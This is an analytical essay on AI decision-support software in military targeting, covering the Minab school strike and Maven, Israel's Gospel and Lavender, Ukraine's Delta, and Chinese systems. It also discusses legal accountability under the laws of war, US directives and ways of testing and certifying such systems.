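The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg, gives this sequence:

- **By about 2017:** walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military area.
- **2018:** commercial satellite images showed a football field and brightly painted buildings.
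- **2019:** an American analyst recorded changes at the site, in a system separate from the main targeting database.
- **2026:** the main database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials used images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. Images that old would date from about 2019, when the football field was already visible, so either the reported age is imprecise or somebody missed what they showed. The full report might explain the discrepancy.

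This kind of fault lies in the data, so even a program that ranked targets perfectly would have treated the school as a military site if it worked from the main database. The United States made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after failing to record the embassy's move in its databases.

Press reports point to several possible reasons why nobody caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, says that preparing target lists used to take staff hours and that Maven did much of that work in minutes. Nobody on the teams that look for risks to civilians had reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete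 Hegseth had sharply scaled back the office responsible for preventing such strikes, according to Michigan Public (2026).

In July, three CNN sources gave a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. The New Arab's summary doesn't identify that platform as Maven.

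| Claim | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Tomahawk fragments, a preliminary military finding | The full findings |
| US forces used Maven to choose targets in the campaign | Statements by named officials | What Maven displayed for this site |
| The main database was out of date | Unnamed officials, in several reports | Why nobody corrected it after 2019 |
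| Staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg | Whether those people handled this target |
| Senior officials ignored warnings | Three unnamed sources, through CNN | Whether an alert concerned this site |
| An AI model picked the school as a target | None in these accounts | How the site got onto the final list |

The claims about reliance on Maven and about ignored warnings point to different failures. If staff assumed the intelligence was sound because the software raised no warning, they showed automation bias. If there were warnings and officials overrode them to save time, the cause was pressure from their superiors, and a better warning system would not have helped. Both may have happened in different offices.

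Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. People familiar with the contracts say the government is responsible for the data. However, a contract doesn't control what a tired officer expects from Maven, and training could have corrected that expectation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand account.

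The new check is worth having because a computer can compare the date of every image with the date of every record. But it could also make staff even more confident in targets that it doesn't flag. If it reads only the main database, it would miss a note like the analyst's from 2019, so its value depends on which records the software can access.

A faster pace of strikes makes rare errors matter more. If one target file in 1,000 were as badly out of date as Minab's, and nobody caught any of them, 13,000 strikes would include 13 such cases. Planners could have used the time they saved on assembling lists to check each file again. The accounts suggest that, under orders for an overwhelming assault, they used it to strike more targets instead.

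### The language model inside Maven

Maven's chat and analysis tools use a language model supplied by another company. In early 2026 the supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. News reports said US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over contract terms. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its existing limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by about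 May 2026. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile agreed to provide models on classified networks, but it was unclear which would run in Maven. Mazol and Stanley praised Maven in September, but neither named the model it used in the remarks that Harper reports.

Commanders can lose part of a command system during a war because of a supplier's terms or a government order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and would never be again. NATO says its version works with any AI model, including those of Meta and the French company Mistral. Being able to switch models is a sensible precaution, but models differ in how they plan and how readily they escalate a crisis, so staff would have to test the replacement and learn its weaknesses from the beginning.

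### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In a November 2023 article about its targeting directorate, the army credited the system with producing targets quickly. That month the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that a former intelligence officer had called the result a "mass assassination factory". The army replied that it attacks military targets and follows international law.

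Abraham's second investigation, in April 2024, was about Lavender, which scores people instead of buildings. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved wide use of its lists after checking a sample and finding about 90% of the identifications correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

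The army denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its output is not a list of people the army may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about what that person did. The figure of 20 seconds per name is therefore more informative than anything officials have said about Maven, because it describes the review itself rather than the number of strikes. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and finding them would require a much slower review.

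Outsiders can't check the officers' account or the army's denial against records, because the sample, the list and the score at which Lavender marked a person are all secret. Nobody knows how typical the 20 seconds were. The officers' account is more credible than a single leak because several of them independently described similar procedures. But it doesn't establish how many people died because of a wrong score, since a person could be on the list without being the target of an attack.

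### Ukraine's Delta

Delta is closer to a common operational picture than to a target-ranking program. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, began developing it before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, and Ukraine's defence ministry later took it over. Delta gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a digital map that users can open on a laptop or tablet. The government formally approved it for use across the forces in February 2023. Developers have also added other applications, including drone video, mission planning and secure chat.

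AI came later and does a narrower job. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a program called Avengers, which analyses the drone video in Delta, recognises about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. If that number counts detections, a tank filmed by five drones could be counted five times. The ministry hasn't published the share of false detections. It also has an interest in impressing allies and Russia, although thousands of soldiers use Delta daily and would notice if it were useless.

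Delta's record is better evidence about shared data than about recommendations. It has worked for years under attack, on ordinary devices, in a war where both sides jam communications. Attackers who can't break the software may still get in by deceiving its users. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that somebody had used a compromised defence ministry email account to send Delta users false notices about updating their security certificates, with malware attached.

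### What outsiders know about Chinese systems

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its command software has no comparable wartime record. Outsiders know about it from research papers, patents, procurement notices and foreign governments. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system and strike them. These reports are an adversary's interpretation of Chinese doctrine, and the Pentagon writes them for Congress, which decides its budget.

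In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper from the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, where researchers had built an "AI commander" to play the supreme commander in large simulated wars. It operated only in the laboratory. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. These are the developers' own figures, and as with the American trials, the number of scenarios doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

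Procurement notices are somewhat stronger evidence because they show what a military wants to buy, but they don't show whether the product arrived, worked or reached a headquarters. CSET's 2024 review of Chinese-language journals found that Chinese military writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could neither understand nor trust. American officers have the same complaints, though China's military has less combat data to learn from.

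## Who answers for a decision that software recommended, and how is the software tested?

A commander who orders an attack answers for it, whether a staff officer or a program suggested it. The officers who plan the attack also have legal duties, but none of the responsibility passes to the software, which can't be tried or disciplined. It is less clear how much commanders and planners must know about advice they can't fully check.

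### The law a commander applies

Three principles of the law of armed conflict govern every attack. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, take them from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects.
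- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible measures to limit harm to civilians.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept the core of these principles as customary law.

Suppose the frigate's fires cell wants to attack a launcher on the coast. Distinction requires the staff to establish that the vehicle is a launcher. Proportionality requires them to weigh the three civilians the larger weapon would probably kill against the advantage of destroying the launcher. Precautions include considering the smaller weapon and, if there is time, sending a drone for another look. The same rules apply to a target that appeared five minutes ago, although fewer precautions are feasible.

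Courts judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, even if the result was terrible. After the Second World War, a Nuremberg tribunal acquitted General Lothar Rendulic over the destruction he had ordered in northern Norway, because he had acted on his honest judgement of the facts. In the Galić case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

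A shared data layer makes it harder to decide what information was "available" to a commander, because it may let a commander open thousands of reports without giving any extra time to read them. The 2019 note about the Minab site was outside the main targeting database. Whether it counts as available to the officers who approved the strike would depend on who could open it and whether a careful staff would have looked.

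### Advice that nobody can fully check

One answer is to treat software like a human analyst. Trabucco and Larsen point out that technology has long informed targeting, and that a commander with legal advisers still makes the decision. A commander can't retrace every step of a human analyst's reasoning either. On this view, a commander can reasonably rely on software that has a good record and whose advice fits the other evidence.

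An analyst can answer questions about a conclusion, but with some machine-learning systems, nobody can trace how the program reached its answer or confirm that it worked as intended. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend telling Danish commanders about a system's training, testing and risks. For example, a commander may not be able to find out why a program gave one sound a score of 80% for "submarine", but can learn that developers tested it in waters where submarines were much more common.

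In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) question the word "support", because such systems can also diminish the human role. They propose practical guidance, training and possibly binding rules to ensure that people assess the software's output critically.

Better software may also raise the standard commanders are held to. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty as the tools improve, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting. Better software could also change which precautions are feasible. If a program can compare the date of every image with the date of every target record in seconds, a commander will find it hard to defend not running it.

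Trabucco and Larsen are firmest about known faults. They say a responsible commander must stop using a system if there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. The rule is useful, but the law sets no number for "reasonable doubt". Suppose tests put a program's error rate at 5%, and a unit finds three mistakes in its first 20 recommendations. Even if the 5% rate is correct, at least three mistakes would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The staff can decide before an operation how many errors will make them stop, which is easier than arguing about it during an attack.

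The most workable standard combines these answers. The commander should know where the software has performed well, have the staff check each important recommendation against other evidence, and stop using the software when its record no longer justifies relying on it.

### Applying the standard to Gospel and Lavender

Trabucco and Larsen apply this law to two Israeli systems, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. They describe a "targeting room" where a legal adviser, an intelligence officer, an operations officer and weapons specialists examine Gospel's proposals, just as they would examine proposals from human analysts. Gospel could produce 200 targets in ten days, while 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days to produce as many. That raises the rate from one target a day to 20, so a single room working eight hours a day would have 24 minutes for each target instead of the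 full eight hours.

They conclude that a commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to Gospel, because people authorise the targets at several levels. This settles who is responsible, but not whether a particular commander acted reasonably, which depends on what the people in the room checked in those 24 minutes and what they knew about Gospel's errors.

For Lavender, they use tests of "meaningful human control" that campaigners wrote for autonomous weapons. One comes from Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article, and has three parts:

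- **Information:** the operator must know the context, including why someone or something has suggested this target. Trabucco and Larsen think Lavender's analysts keep their awareness of the situation, although relying on the software's assessment introduces a new risk. This is generous, since a score alone doesn't explain why a person is on the list.
- **Action:** a person must take a positive step to start the attack. Lavender's users do, but Trabucco and Larsen doubt that the reported 20 seconds of checking satisfies the purpose of this requirement.
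- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for it. Using Lavender doesn't remove their criminal liability.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, also asks for enough time to deliberate, and 20 seconds isn't enough. The Israeli army disputes the officers' account of Lavender. According to Trabucco and Larsen, Israeli protocol requires the chief of staff or the deputy to approve an attack on an individual, which is hard to reconcile with such quick checks. A court would need the approval records to decide which account is right.

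### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. States disagree on whether this covers software that only gives advice.

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued in 2021 that it can. She proposed four criteria, which appear in the table as questions about two programs from the frigate example.

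| Question | Program that ranks launchers for attack | Program that forecasts fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| Could it make the law harder to follow? | Yes, it may list civilian vehicles | Rarely |
| Is it integral to military decisions? | Yes | Yes, for supply |
| Does it give advice to act on, as well as displaying data? | Yes | Yes |
| Do its users intend it to contribute, even indirectly, to harm on the battlefield? | Yes | No, although the fuel lets the escorts fight |

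Trabucco and Larsen reply that procurement could address many of these concerns, since a military buyer would test such software extensively before using it. They also suggest adding a legal review designed for AI that isn't a weapon.

That last suggestion is the most convincing part of their reply. Ordinary acceptance tests show whether a product works, but a program could pass them and still reliably recommend targets that are unlawful to attack. Much of procurement is also closed to the public. An Article 36 review has limits too, because each state judges its own weapons. The name of the review matters less than whether a lawyer examines how the staff will use the software, and does so again when that use changes.

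### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. On a plain reading, it does not cover software that only ranks plans for a staff, unless engineers connect that software to a launcher with no approval step in between.

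The directive requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security explains that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop therefore describes practice more than any rule in this directive. The directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this exclusion because the agency has used armed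 drones.

Newer products are harder to place in these categories. Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents fit, because the autonomy may lie in the network that connects the weapons. In its example, a brigade sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and break the law, it is unclear how much responsibility falls on the commander who approved the original target.

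On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer directive may have replaced the 2023 text.

### Which rules are binding?

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the same memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 states that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, NDTV reports.

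Congress may set firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. The annual defence legislation was still a bill in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal on which the committee's draft is based, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

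Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The UN's New Agenda for Peace sought a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and negotiators were still discussing draft text in 2025. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that this focus has drawn attention away from software that shapes earlier decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has helped to fill that gap with a 2024 report, published with the Geneva Academy, on an expert consultation about AI in military decisions on the use of force.

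| Text or position | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Targeting, whatever the source of the advice; weapons reviews | Yes, on states that joined it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in US weapon systems | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Autonomous weapons and military AI | No, unless Congress passes it |
| Political declaration on military AI | Responsible use, including training against automation bias | No |
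| NATO's AI strategy, 2021 | Principles of responsible use | No, it is a policy commitment |
| UN talks | Mainly autonomous weapons | No treaty yet |
| Red Cross publications | How the law applies to AI | No, but governments and courts may draw on them |

The binding treaty says nothing specific about AI advice, and most texts that do mention military AI are voluntary or concern weapons.

### What a useful test measures

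Developers usually test a program on stored data that they kept out of its training. This first step is necessary, but the test data often come from the same places and conditions as the training data. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note that a program trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. They also cite a 2022 review which found that few battle models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

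Tests on stored data also leave out the staff. Probasco and colleagues recommend evaluating the people and the software as one system. For the frigate, testers could include planners using the software, a group that DASH-3 lacked, and give some teams an hour and others five minutes. They could also cut the satellite link, delay reports and insert a false position, then measure whether the teams notice and how good their final decisions are.

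An update can make a program more accurate and still let more mistakes past the staff, at least until they learn its new weaknesses. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. The staff know its weak spots and catch 40 of them, so ten get through. A new version fixes 40 of the old mistakes but makes 30 new ones in situations where the staff have learned to trust it. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. If the staff catch eight of the ten remaining old mistakes but only three of the new ones, 29 now get through.

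Showing that serious mistakes are rare takes many trials. If a program makes none in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a serious mistake. At half an hour each, a single team would need 1,500 hours. A force can't repeat the full test after every update, so it needs a smaller set of difficult cases for routine changes and the full test when the underlying model changes.

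Official testers have published only part of what such an evaluation needs. GAO's summary of the Army's NGC2 tests and the figures from Maven's officials don't show how often people using the software make the right decision. NGC2's security scans don't show this either, because a program could pass them while recommending bad targets.

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking AI systems in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, even though it might have considerably more work to do.

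### Officers, certificates and incident records

Probasco and colleagues, several of whom work at CSET, propose five measures for units that use decision-support software:

1. Commanders set the time, place and purpose for which the unit may use it, and withdraw permission when conditions change.
2. Operators study and practise with the software. Those involved in lethal decisions also pass an examination.
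3. The unit, as well as the software, goes through regular certification.
4. One officer in the unit advises colleagues on AI and passes on warnings. CSET calls this person a "Responsible AI Officer".
5. That officer records failures and harm, as safety officers do for accidents.

Certifying the military unit that uses the software is the most important addition to ordinary software testing, because a unit can change how it uses a program without changing the program. According to press accounts that Probasco and colleagues cite, people closely supervised Israel's targeting systems before October 2023 but stopped checking targets individually afterwards. A certificate for the software alone would have remained valid despite that change in supervision.

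Incident records can also help other units. If the frigate's staff notice that a plan omits the time needed to rig the tow, nobody is harmed, but another staff may receive the same faulty plan tomorrow. The Senate draft would create a central repository of incidents, including near misses. Probasco and colleagues propose publishing some reports, partly so that a rival is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Secrecy will limit how many a force can publish. Officers may also hesitate to report a failure that embarrasses their commander, so the AI officer needs a way to report outside the unit.

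These measures take people and time. Fleet operations centers have had to choose their AI leads from existing staff, and a responsible-AI officer who already has another full-time job may do little more than sign forms. Delay can also be dangerous if a new program would detect missiles sooner, because ships have to use the older one until testing ends.

The Pentagon already applies the argument about delay to counter-drone weapons. Under a memorandum described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and legal reviews are generally allowed ten days. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change creates a new risk". On 10 November 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of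 recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* on a corrected version of guidance also meant to speed up approvals.

If the Pentagon extended these rules to decision-support software, it would have to decide which updates count as material. A new language model should count even if the screen looks the same. The memorandum's temporary and conditional approvals would suit such software, because a commander could allow its use for fuel planning while testers examine its target rankings. The memorandum also requires officials to give written reasons for refusing a request. They should also give written reasons for approving software that recommends targets, so that an investigator can later establish what the commander could have known about the software's faults.
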